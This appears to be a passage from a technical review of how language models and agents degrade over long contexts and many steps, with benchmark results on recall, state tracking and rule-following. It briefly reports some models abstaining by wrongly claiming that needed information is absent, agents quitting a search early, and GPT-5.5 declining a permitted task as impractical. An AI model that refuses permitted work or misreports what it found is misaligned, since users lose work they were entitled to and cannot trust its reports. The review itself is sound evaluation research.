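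Most of the experiments extend the needle test. For each combination of needle and surrounding text, the researchers gave each model 88 prompts, covering eight input lengths and eleven needle positions, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. Refusals were negligible, at 69 of 194,480 calls.

**Needle-question similarity.** The researchers used two haystacks, Graham's essays and a set of research papers, and wrote one question and eight needles for each. Some needles closely repeated the question's wording and others answered it loosely. The researchers measured the match with cosine similarity, which approaches 1 when an embedding model represents two texts as close in meaning. Scores ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essay needles and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the paper needles. In short inputs, the stronger models did well even on loose matches. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for loose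 matches than for close ones. The question and needle stayed the same, so their difficulty alone cannot explain the fall. The needle's position made no notable difference, unlike in *Lost in the Middle*, where accuracy followed a U-shape. The experiment used only two questions, so the rates of decline may not apply to other material.

**Distractors.** The essay question asked for the best writing advice the author got from a college classmate. The researchers added sentences that nearly answered it: advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice the author no longer rated highly. One distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. In one combination of needle and haystack, the distractor about the high-school classmate lowered accuracy the most, and wrong answers most often repeated that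 sentence or the one about the worst advice.

Claude models gave the fewest invented answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often abstained, stating that they could not find an answer. GPT models gave the most invented answers, often confidently. An accuracy score counts both abstentions and invented answers as failures, but an agent that cannot find the user's permission may stop and ask, while one that mistakes a similar sentence for permission may go ahead. A builder should therefore count abstentions and wrong answers separately.

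A needle's similarity to the surrounding text, at least as these embeddings measure it, does not predict how hard it is to find. Among Graham's essays, needles about research papers were easier to find than needles about writing, which were more similar to the essays. Among research papers, the two kinds were about equally easy to find, even though the difference in similarity was larger there (0.654 against 0.394, compared with 0.529 against 0.368 among the essays).

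Shuffling the sentences of the haystack had a clearer effect. All 18 models did better with the shuffled text than with coherent essays of the same length. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text affects how models distribute attention, but did not test this. Random filler may make a model look more robust than it is, so a builder will get a more realistic measure of the decline by using tool output from the agent's own past sessions.

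LongMemEval tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about earlier conversations. The researchers tested models on 306 of its prompts, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and on versions of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did significantly better on the short versions. Reasoning before answering raised scores at both lengths, but scores on the long prompts remained lower.

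Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they abstained. Asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. The same caution that helped these models avoid errors from distractors lowered their scores here. Because the experiment tested only two lengths, it measures how far scores fell but can't identify the length at which the decline began.

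**Repeated words.** The last experiment asked models to copy a text that repeats one word and contains a single different word, such as "apples" among many repeats of "apple". The texts had 25 to 10,000 words, and there were 1,090 prompts for each of seven word pairs. The score measured how many single-character edits separated the copy from the original. Accuracy fell in every model family as the text grew, though not always smoothly. GPT-4 Turbo had a local peak at around 500 words. Models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early in the text.

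The errors also differed by model family. Gemini models began to produce words that were not in the input at around 500–750 words. Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote about needing a break and going to the beach. Claude Opus 4's scores fell least steeply among the Claude models, but it refused 2.89% of the tasks, in some cases to avoid reproducing copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%. The scores exclude these refusals. The experiment also tests long writing as much as long reading, because the output grows with the input. This differs from the task of an agent that reads 100,000 tokens and writes a one-line command.

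### How the eight-needle MRCR test works

MRCR stands for multi-round co-reference resolution. Google introduced it, and OpenAI later released an open version. Laboratories and the press now often quote its second version, MRCR v2, with eight needles. Mai and Attia describe the procedure in OpenAI's version:

1. A program builds a long conversation in which a user asks for short pieces of writing, such as a formal letter about erasers or a scene about readings.
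2. It includes the same request several times, for example for a riddle about cars, with a different riddle in reply each time. With eight needles, there are eight such requests.
3. At the end, it asks the model to repeat one of the riddles by number, say the sixth, and to put a random string of letters in front.
4. If the string is missing, the score is 0. Otherwise a standard Python function compares the response with the correct text and gives a score between 0 and 1.

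The model cannot solve this task by matching words, because all eight requests are identical. It has to find them, keep track of their order and copy the right reply. The task is also a good test of how input length affects performance, because the number of competing requests stays at seven however much other conversation surrounds them.

The score measures the similarity between two texts, not the share of riddles the model got right. The Python function doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the texts. A model that returns the wrong riddle still scores 0.30 if each text has 200 characters and 60 of them match. Low scores therefore overstate how often a model finds the right item.

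### MRCR scores of 2026 models

The figures below are for MRCR v2. The news site Aigazine reports the figures for 256,000 tokens and those for Gemini 3 Pro. The trade magazine R&D World reports the 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Aigazine also gives 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 in another setup. The last column comes from Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, which cites OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) for its table.

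| Model | At 256K tokens | At 1M tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9–93.0% | 76.0–78.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% | – |

Only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro have scores at two input lengths, so slopes can be calculated only for them. Over two doublings, Opus 4.6 lost 14–17 points (7–8.5 per doubling) and Gemini 3 Pro lost 21 (about 10 per doubling). The slopes are fairly close in points, but Opus 4.6 kept more than four-fifths of its score while Gemini 3 Pro kept just over half. However, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly tripled for Opus 4.6, from 7–8 points to 22–24, and grew by less than half for Gemini 3 Pro. The shortfall is the more useful measure for a builder who needs an agent to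 be right nearly every time, and it shows that even Opus 4.6's decline is serious.

The score doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. This is the safest comparison between models, since both scores come from the same developer and cover the same range of lengths. The rise in Claude models is larger, from 18.5% to 76%, but Sonnet 4.5 belongs to a line that Anthropic ranks below Opus, so a difference in model class may account for part of it.

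The 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 is 44 points below the 76% for Opus 4.6, if the two figures are comparable. Input length cannot explain the drop, because Opus 4.7 was tested on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, which should be slightly easier than the full million used for Opus 4.6. A different reasoning setting could explain some of the gap, and the Opus 4.7 figure appears in a competitor's announcement. But the newer model may also be worse at this task. Builders cannot assume that an upgrade reduces the decline, and should repeat their own test before they switch.

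### Why published scores are hard to compare

Scores with similar length labels can come from inputs of different lengths. A score for the range 512K–1M averages over shorter inputs than a score at 1M, so it would be 3 or 4 points higher for a model with the slope of Opus 4.6, and higher still for one that declines faster. Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. Mai and Attia counted tokens by splitting text at spaces, so their 128,000 "tokens" are words and would come to more in most models' own tokenizers. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports that inputs of 512,000 tokens by the Llama 3 tokenizer often came to more than 600,000 for commercial models.

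Reasoning settings can change both a model's overall score and how steeply that score falls as the input grows. LEAPS, a benchmark of 12 long-context tasks, gave reasoning models 16,000 extra tokens for thinking. Some used all of these without giving an answer, so a curve from such a test partly measures whether the model finishes within its allowance. Two open models, Qwen3.5-35B and Nemotron-3-30B, did substantially worse than their base models, which answered directly. Doubling the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 brought little further improvement.

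Different versions of a test also share the same name. When Mai and Attia looked at developers' own results in 2025, they found several versions of both the needle test and MRCR in use. Google had used an internal MRCR that outsiders could not run, and Meta had not specified its version of the needle test. Tests also treat refusals differently. Chroma left them out of its repeated-words scores, while MRCR scores any response without the random string as zero. Two scores are comparable only if the version, number of needles, length, tokenizer, reasoning setting and treatment of refusals all match.

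### Facts that change during the text

MRCR tests whether a model can find something already in the text, but an agent often needs to work out something the text doesn't state, such as the current contents of a file after ten edits. Researchers call this state tracking. *StateBench* (Wiggers, 2026), the announcement of a benchmark that the research institute Ai2 released in November 2026, gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife just before a murder, so the reader has to update what both characters are holding.

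*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduces StateBench, sorts state-tracking problems into four tiers. Each problem gives several variables a starting value, changes them between 8 and 64,000 times, and asks for the final values. The researchers generated a problem for one tier and derived the other three tiers' versions from it, so all four have the same number of variables and the same positions of changes, and differ only in the kind of change. They tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

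| Tier | How a value changes | Example | Result for the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | It never changes | x is 4 | Strong |
| Aperiodic | A new value replaces it | x is 4, then x is 2 | Strong |
| Soluble | The new value depends on the old one | x increases by 5 | Falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| General finite | Two variables swap values | x and y trade places | Falls to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens |

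A model needs only the latest statement about a value to find it if the value was simply replaced, but it needs every statement since the last reset to find a running total, and missing one change makes the answer wrong. Both tasks can use texts of the same length with the same number of changes, so length alone cannot explain the difference between the tiers.

An agent's rules can fall into different tiers. "Never email customers" stays fixed for the whole session. If the user moves a deadline twice, each new date replaces the last. "Spend no more than $500 in total" requires keeping a running total, which these models fail to do in long StateBench problems. The comparison is imperfect because StateBench problems consist almost entirely of changes, while an agent may make a handful of purchases among thousands of lines of other text. An agent can also calculate the total with code instead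 of from its context.

Wording also affects the results. The researchers wrote every problem in six formats and tried them on smaller models, including two 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. The models did much better when a problem resembled a RULER task than when it described the same changes as edits to spreadsheet cells. A builder who wants to know how an agent handles changing facts should therefore test it in the format of its own logs.

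LEAPS found a similar split with more varied tasks. Yen and colleagues tested 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Their state-tracking tasks include following balls under swapped cups, maintaining a list of buy and sell orders, and working out the final state of code after a series of real commits. Other tasks require the model to learn a pattern, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's earlier games. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores on recall tasks stayed nearly level, while state-tracking scores declined steadily. Pattern learning sometimes improved at first, because the model had more examples, and then declined. Some models lost as much as 80% of their 8,000-token score.

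At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect on recall. On the order list, the cups, and a similar task with piles of coins, they often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing. The researchers had told them not to use code, so these results measure what a model can work out from the text itself.

### Whether newer models have removed the decline

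When the best models search a long text for a fact, most of the decline that Chroma measured in 2025 is gone. The flat recall scores in LEAPS are strong evidence of this, and they contradict the view that an attention budget means every added token causes a noticeable loss on every task. On MRCR v2 the decline has shrunk but remains, with the best scores in the table in the seventies near a million tokens. On running totals and swaps, models from September 2026 still fail at lengths that many agents reach in one session.

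The state-tracking results do not establish that the decline has only moved to harder tasks. In most of these tests, a longer input also contains more updates, so the problem grows with the text, as it does in Graphwalks. A model that made one mistake in every thousand updates would fail 63% of problems with 1,000 updates, even if it handled the last update as reliably as the first.

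## Separating the effect of length from the effect of many steps

An agent that fails late in a run has a long context and many steps behind it, and either could be the cause. The model may have used the text less reliably as it grew, or it may have been as reliable as at the start but had more chances to make a mistake. Deleting old tool output helps if the text is the problem, but if the number of steps is the problem, the builder needs a shorter task or a check after each step. Experiments that change one and hold the other fixed find that both matter. They also point to the agent's own earlier mistakes as a further cause.

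### How small error rates compound

A task's horizon, H, is the number of dependent steps an agent must get right to finish it. If each step succeeds with probability r, the task succeeds with probability r^H. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. With a 99.5% chance per step, it finishes 61% of the time.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find H, the number of steps in the longest task an agent can finish with a given success rate s: H = ln(s) / ln(r). At a 50% success rate, H is 69 steps when r = 0.99 and 138 steps when r = 0.995. Raising r by half a percentage point, a gain that would barely show in a short test, doubles the length of task the agent can handle.

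The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents can do better than the formula predicts because they repair some mistakes, for example by running a test and fixing the failures. They do worse if later steps are less reliable than early ones.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applies the same idea to time. If an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute the task would take a human, doubling the task's length squares the success probability, so 80% becomes 64%. The model doesn't include context length, so a success rate that falls as tasks get longer is not by itself evidence of context rot.

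### LOCA-bench: the same request in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) keeps the request given to the agent fixed and enlarges the environment the agent has to explore. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from a course website and from emails, and enters them in a spreadsheet. A program can generate this task with few or many courses, and can add exceptions and distracting announcements.

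The benchmark has 15 tasks in seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each task has five random versions at every size, for a total of 525 samples. Size means the number of tokens in all the tool outputs an agent would need to read, so an agent's actual context can be smaller or larger. A script checks the final state of the environment and marks each run as a success or a failure.

| Model | 8K | 64K | 128K | Share of the 8K score kept at 128K |
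|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 33% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 20.0% | 29% |
| GLM-4.7 | 76.0% | 28.0% | 10.7% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 11% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best on small environments but declined more than GPT-5.2 as they grew. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, its success rate fell by 62 points and GPT-5.2's fell by 33, which turned a 24-point lead into a slight deficit. With about 75 runs per score, chance could explain the gap at 128,000 tokens, but hardly the difference between the two declines. Kimi K2 Thinking started just above GPT-5.2 and ended with about a fifth of GPT-5.2's success rate. A builder who tests only on small inputs would see almost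 no difference between those two models.

These slopes reflect both length and the amount of work, because larger environments have more courses and therefore more exams to find, match and enter. For most models, the number of tool calls and the length of the run rose with the size of the environment up to 96,000 tokens and then levelled off, but accuracy kept falling. GPT-5.2 fell from 44.0% at 96,000 tokens to 21.3% at 256,000. The agents were leaving much of the extra material unread, although they may have stopped reading because their context was crowded.

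Some runs also exceeded the model's context window, so the program kept only the most recent text. At the 128,000-token size, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens in a window of 200,000, while GPT-5.2's averaged 141,000 in a window of 400,000. Claude had to repeat tool calls to recover results it had lost. Its steeper slope may therefore reflect its smaller window as much as weaker use of long context.

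Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw in small environments:

- Incomplete reasoning across sources. One agent used the exam dates from the course website and ignored those in the emails.
- Broken instructions. The request told the agent to keep a file's column names, and it wrote its results under different ones.
- Stopping early. An agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.
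- Distorted facts. An agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

The agent that stopped after 100 products could make that error only because the environment had grown past one page of results. The error with the column names is better evidence of an effect of length, because the instruction about them is the same at every environment size. These are individual examples, and the paper gives no counts for each kind of error.

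### A study that blames steps alone

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and that context length does not. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs. In three of its four task families, the model receives a series of operations and must report the result. It tracks account balances, follows a variable through reassignments or applies edits to a short string. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways:

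- Natural: one operation per turn, with the full history in view.
- Compressed: one operation per turn, but with only a recent part of the history and a carried-over state.
- Padded: all the operations in a single turn.

Mittal measured the decline as a logit slope, the change in the log odds of success each time the number of operations doubles. The slope was −0.44 for the natural version, −0.69 for the compressed one and −0.40 for the padded one, so each doubling cut the odds of success by about a third in the natural and padded versions and by half in the compressed one. The natural version had the highest success rate at every horizon. Because shortening the context made the decline steeper, Mittal infers that length was not the cause.

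Besides shortening the context, however, the compressed version removed the model's record of its earlier work, so a model that carried over a wrong balance could not go back and check it. Mittal acknowledges that the model loses "the scaffold of its own prior reasoning". The result is good evidence that crude truncation can hurt an agent that needs its history, but it does not show what happens when a builder removes text the agent doesn't need.

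"Padded" is also a misleading name, because that version added no irrelevant text. The study never made the context longer while keeping the operations fixed, so it didn't test the effect of length separately. The longest series had only 32 short operations, so the contexts were probably far shorter than those in which other studies find large losses. The models were also small or old. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the largest open one was DeepSeek-V3.

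The fourth family is closer to real agent work. The agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool, and each result reveals where to look next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded at two steps, and none did better than 33% at sixteen. Mittal did not run the compressed and padded versions on this family, so we can't tell how much of the steep decline comes from the number of steps and how much from length. Errors compounding at a constant rate per step don't explain the decline on their own either. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at eight steps, which would imply about 75% at sixteen if every step were equally reliable, but it scored 13%.

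Mittal's projections for longer tasks also don't follow directly from its mean reliability per step. The paper gives a mean of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 over eight steps and 0.24 over a hundred, but 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projections could still make sense as averages over very different models and tasks. If half of the cases had a per-step reliability of 0.99 and the other half 0.23, the mean would be 0.61, and the average success rate would be 0.46 over eight steps and 0.18 over a hundred. In that case, the projections would combine cases that nearly always succeed with cases that nearly always fail, and no single agent would follow the projected curve.

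Mixtures of this kind also limit what a success curve can show. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a common curve, in which the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, can arise even if the risk within every task is constant. The agent fails the hard tasks early, and because the remaining tasks are easier, it appears to have become more reliable. The same curve is also compatible with a risk that rises within each task. To tell these possibilities apart, a tester needs repeated runs and a record of when each run first went wrong.

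### The same steps with more text

Zhao also directly tested whether a step stays equally reliable in a longer task. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. A 48-step task begins with the same 24 steps as its short version, so Zhao could compare those steps in both.

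In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it went on to step 48. Three further experiments with new problems found a difference in the same direction, including one with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another developer. Calculating r^H from accuracy on short tasks therefore gives too optimistic an estimate, at least on this task.

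Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists. Lengthening the lists to 48 entries while still asking for only 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for 48 values instead of 24, with the lists unchanged, lowered it by only about 1 to 4 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the total loss was larger, and the longer lists accounted for about half of it. These results are evidence against the claim that only the number of steps matters. But the longer lists added just 144 tokens, so a context window filling up can hardly explain the loss. The added entries looked like the ones the model needed, so they may have acted as distractors.

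In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added far more text. They split web tasks into two parts, such as finding an airport hotel and later finding restaurants near the same airport. Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length. Without these records, o4-mini succeeded in 46.2% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 44.4%. At 150,000 tokens, their success rates fell to 21.2% and 2.7%.

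The work left to do was nearly the same in both conditions, so the number of steps can't explain a drop this large. But the agent began the second part on the website where the last unrelated task had ended, and had to find its own way back. Many failed agents never returned and carried on with the unrelated task. Part of the loss therefore comes from the misleading starting point and from recent text that looked like a current assignment, rather than from length itself.

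### The same amount of text with more steps

The opposite comparison holds the amount of text constant and changes the number of turns. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions about records of an agent guessing a hidden item from feedback and search results. In the concise format, the search tool returns only the items that match every condition, so it takes hundreds of short turns to fill the context. In the verbose format, the tool returns a full list for each condition, so it takes far fewer turns to produce the same amount of text.

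| Where the answer is | Format | Tokens the model must go through to find the evidence | GPT-4.1 accuracy at 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on guesses | Verbose, few turns | 536 | 68.2% |
| Feedback on guesses | Concise, many turns | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Search results | Concise, many turns | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Search results | Verbose, few turns | 11,440 | 25.3% |

More turns lowered accuracy when the question was about feedback and raised it when the question was about search results. Total length was the same in all four cases, so it cannot explain these differences. Accuracy varied with the number of tokens the model had to go through to answer, although four averages from one model are weak evidence for a general rule. The number of turns also changes the question itself, because fewer guesses leave less to count when the model has to count something in the feedback.

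Related studies find that the amount of work and the surrounding text have separate effects on performance. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on many small items at once, such as film reviews to classify. Performance fell slightly with 20–100 items and collapsed with more. Context length was associated with the decline, but the number of items had a stronger effect. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) separately controls the number of open slots an agent must fill and the number of decoys, and 13 models performed worse as either number rose.

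### Failures that make the context longer

An agent's errors stay in its context and may cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple running-total task. The model had a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. Each turn, it received one word and added that word's number to the total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

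When every earlier answer in the history was correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which is an effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, but wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy even in these models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text tends to follow a series of mistakes with another mistake. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

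Reasoning has not removed the problem in web research, where past failures look like evidence that an answer can't be found. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four large open models on three sets of search questions. As runs grew longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they described as uncertain, long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web questions, GLM-4.7 did this in 58.2% of its runs, and no run ended because the model ran out of space or turns. Asking the agent to continue lowered the share that ended this way only to 57.8%.

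The researchers also used a second model to label each step as progress or struggle. Among GLM-4.7's runs of similar length, those with more struggle generally ended in this kind of failure more often. Longer runs also generally failed this way more often than shorter runs with similar amounts of struggle. This suggests that length and struggle each contribute, but the comparison can't rule out question difficulty as the explanation, because harder questions produce more of both.

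An intervention gives stronger evidence. When Qwen3.5's history was replaced with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 35.0% to 46.6%, while its average number of tool calls rose from 21.7 to 57.7. If the number of steps were the only cause of decline, an agent that took more than twice as many should not have done better. The summaries removed both length and traces of failure, so the result does not show which of the two had lowered accuracy. A drawback was that 38% of runs with summaries ended without an answer. Mittal's agents did worse with a shortened history because they needed all of it, whereas a search agent can discard most of its dead ends.

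Failure can also make a run longer, as the error messages in Yuan and colleagues' failed runs suggested. In an extreme case on a set of data tasks, Gemma without reasoning made 2,757 attempts to edit files, of which 95.4% failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the same configuration's successful runs averaged 82,200 tokens and its failed ones 72,300, so some tasks may need a large context. A plot of success against context size from existing logs will therefore reflect a mixture of causes.

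### A test that separates the two

A builder can separate the effect of length from the effect of many steps by testing three versions of one task. The numbers below are examples, and any task will do if a script can check its steps.

| Version | Dependent steps | Total text |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10,000 tokens |
| Filled | 10 | 100,000 tokens |
| Long | 40 | 100,000 tokens |

The difference between Short and Filled measures the effect of added text, because both have the same steps. The difference between Filled and Long measures the effect of more steps in the same amount of text. The extra steps in Long should be the same kind as the first ten, and no version should exceed the model's context window or let the program cut old text.

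If the agent finishes 90% of the Filled tasks, it should finish about 66% (0.9^4) of the Long tasks, which have four times as many steps, provided that each step is equally reliable. A score near 66% means that the steps are about as reliable as before, so checks between them would help more than deleting text. A much lower score, such as 40%, means that steps became less reliable during the run.

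Filler that contains plausible file names or customer numbers tests distraction as well as length. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), accuracy fell from 100% to 96.25% with up to 1,200 tokens of neutral padding, a difference that chance could explain. With an earlier version of the padding, which happened to introduce the name of a new artifact, accuracy was only 75–80%. Real tool output contains many such names and numbers, so it is worth running Filled twice, once with neutral text and once with logs from the agent's past sessions.

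If Long falls below the prediction, the builder can correct the agent's earlier mistakes in the history and replay the later steps, as Sinha and colleagues did. If the agent recovers, it was reacting to its own errors. If it does no better, the remaining possible causes are the accumulated text and later steps that are harder than they looked.

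## Testing whether rules still hold late in a session

A model can remember early events in a session and still break a rule it received even earlier. In *The lighthouse*, EshAlora (2026) asked 19 models to play out a scene over 30 turns and end every reply with a fixed line. GPT-6 Astra left the line out seven times. In one of those replies, it correctly mentioned a note in a dog's collar, a detail it had added to the story many turns before.

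A builder has to test directly whether an agent's rules still hold after 100,000 tokens, because finding a fact and obeying a rule are different abilities. When a model is asked for a fact, it can use the question to work out what to look for. But it has to apply a rule such as "never use bullet points" to requests that don't mention the rule, often against a habit from training or what the user has just asked for.

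### The chance of keeping every rule

Small failure rates compound across rules as they do across steps. If a model keeps each of m rules with probability q, and failures are independent, it keeps all of them with probability q^m. With 20 rules, that is 82% at q = 0.99 and 36% at q = 0.95. To keep all 20 in 90% of its responses, the model would need a q of about 0.995. Long sessions make this worse, because each rule applies again to every response. A model that keeps one rule in 99% of responses would keep it throughout only 78% of 25-response sessions.

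The formula is inaccurate if the builder measures q for each rule alone, because q falls as rules are added. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with up to ten rules. For ten rules, predictions made by multiplying the success rates of rules tested alone were off by an average of 34 percentage points. The error was 2 points when the rates were measured with all ten rules present. In a similar programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time alongside five others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97% to 2% on the same rule.

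The assumption that rules fail independently can also be wrong. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules failed together, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (always together). For text, the average was 0.017, so the failures were close to independent. Even so, performance levelled off at about 16% as rules were added, whereas a constant q would take it towards zero. For tasks about pictures, the figure was 0.89, because a model that misread the picture broke many rules at once.

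When rules tend to fail in the same responses, q^m underestimates the chance that all m rules hold. In the extreme case, 20 rules with q = 0.95 would all hold in 95% of responses and all fail in the rest. This could happen if the agent's program deleted the one file that contained its rules.

### IFScale and newer tests of many rules

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much longer lists of rules. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words, and a program checks for each word. The score is the average share of words included, so it corresponds to q, not q^m. The best of 20 models included 68% of 500 words. Scores fell in three patterns:

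- Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped early and levelled off at 7–15%.

When the list had 150–200 words, models missed more words from the last third than from the first. Above 300 words, position mattered less. Most errors were complete omissions, not altered forms such as "strategic" for "strategy". Part of the difficulty was fitting the words into the text. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list.

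Newer models do far better on this test. Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents, repeated IFScale in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It found that current models included all 500 words, so it built a vocabulary of 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of them. Some failures at the highest counts had causes other than forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes spent its whole output allowance on reasoning, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and replied that the report was impractical.

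Mixed rules are much harder to follow than lists of words. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules about word counts, required and forbidden words, exact openings and closings, and numbers of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced a response that kept them all. This result is compatible with Arize's, because Eliav counts perfect responses and Arize counts individual words. If a model kept each rule independently with probability q = 0.95, it would keep all 80 only 1.7% of the time, and a single rule that it always broke would bring that rate to zero.

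Placing 160 rules in the system prompt instead of the user's message helped two of the five models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth, so builders can't assume that the system prompt is the better place for a long list of rules.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a single measure for comparing models, the number of rules a model can follow at the same time with a stated reliability. The test uses meaningless text, and each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could follow 37–38 such rules at 95% reliability, and about half as many when replacements were as dense as possible.

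### Drift over the turns of a conversation

In all of these tests, the model receives its rules and task in a single call. Compliance also falls in tests over several turns, but many of those tests add rules along the way. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 test that Kutomanov summarises, models answered questions about images for 20 turns while up to six formatting rules accumulated. The share of rules they followed fell from 81% to 64%. Repeating every rule at the end of the input raised the share by 22 points. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding rules scattered through the conversation.

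*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of rules separately from the number of turns. It simulated 50-turn conversations in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks and sets rules taken from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns". It tested ten open-weight models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and counted a turn as a success only if the response followed every rule in force.

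| Rules in force | Average fall in accuracy, turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the first turn | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three, from the first turn | 38% | 25% |
| One at first, then two more | 63% | 40% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of drift because the number of rules never changes. The third row overstates drift because accuracy depends on one rule at turn 1 but on three at turn 50. But once the third rule arrived, models did worse than in conversations that started with all three, so receiving rules one at a time did make them harder to follow.

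When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, average accuracy returned to its turn-1 level, even at turn 41, so the models could still follow a recent rule late in a conversation. But accuracy then fell faster than it had after turn 1.

When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the program kept only the latest part, so some of the measured drift may have occurred simply because some models no longer had the first-turn rule in their input. Canaverde and colleagues also used a language model as judge, and it wrongly marked about 12% of compliant answers as violations. Those errors lower every score but would not produce a decline by themselves.

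The rules in these conversations came from the user. *@SKILLS* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models followed the system prompt less closely as turns accumulated, and attributes this to the growing amount of text between the system prompt and the current request. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt, so models may drift from it less than from a user's rule about style.

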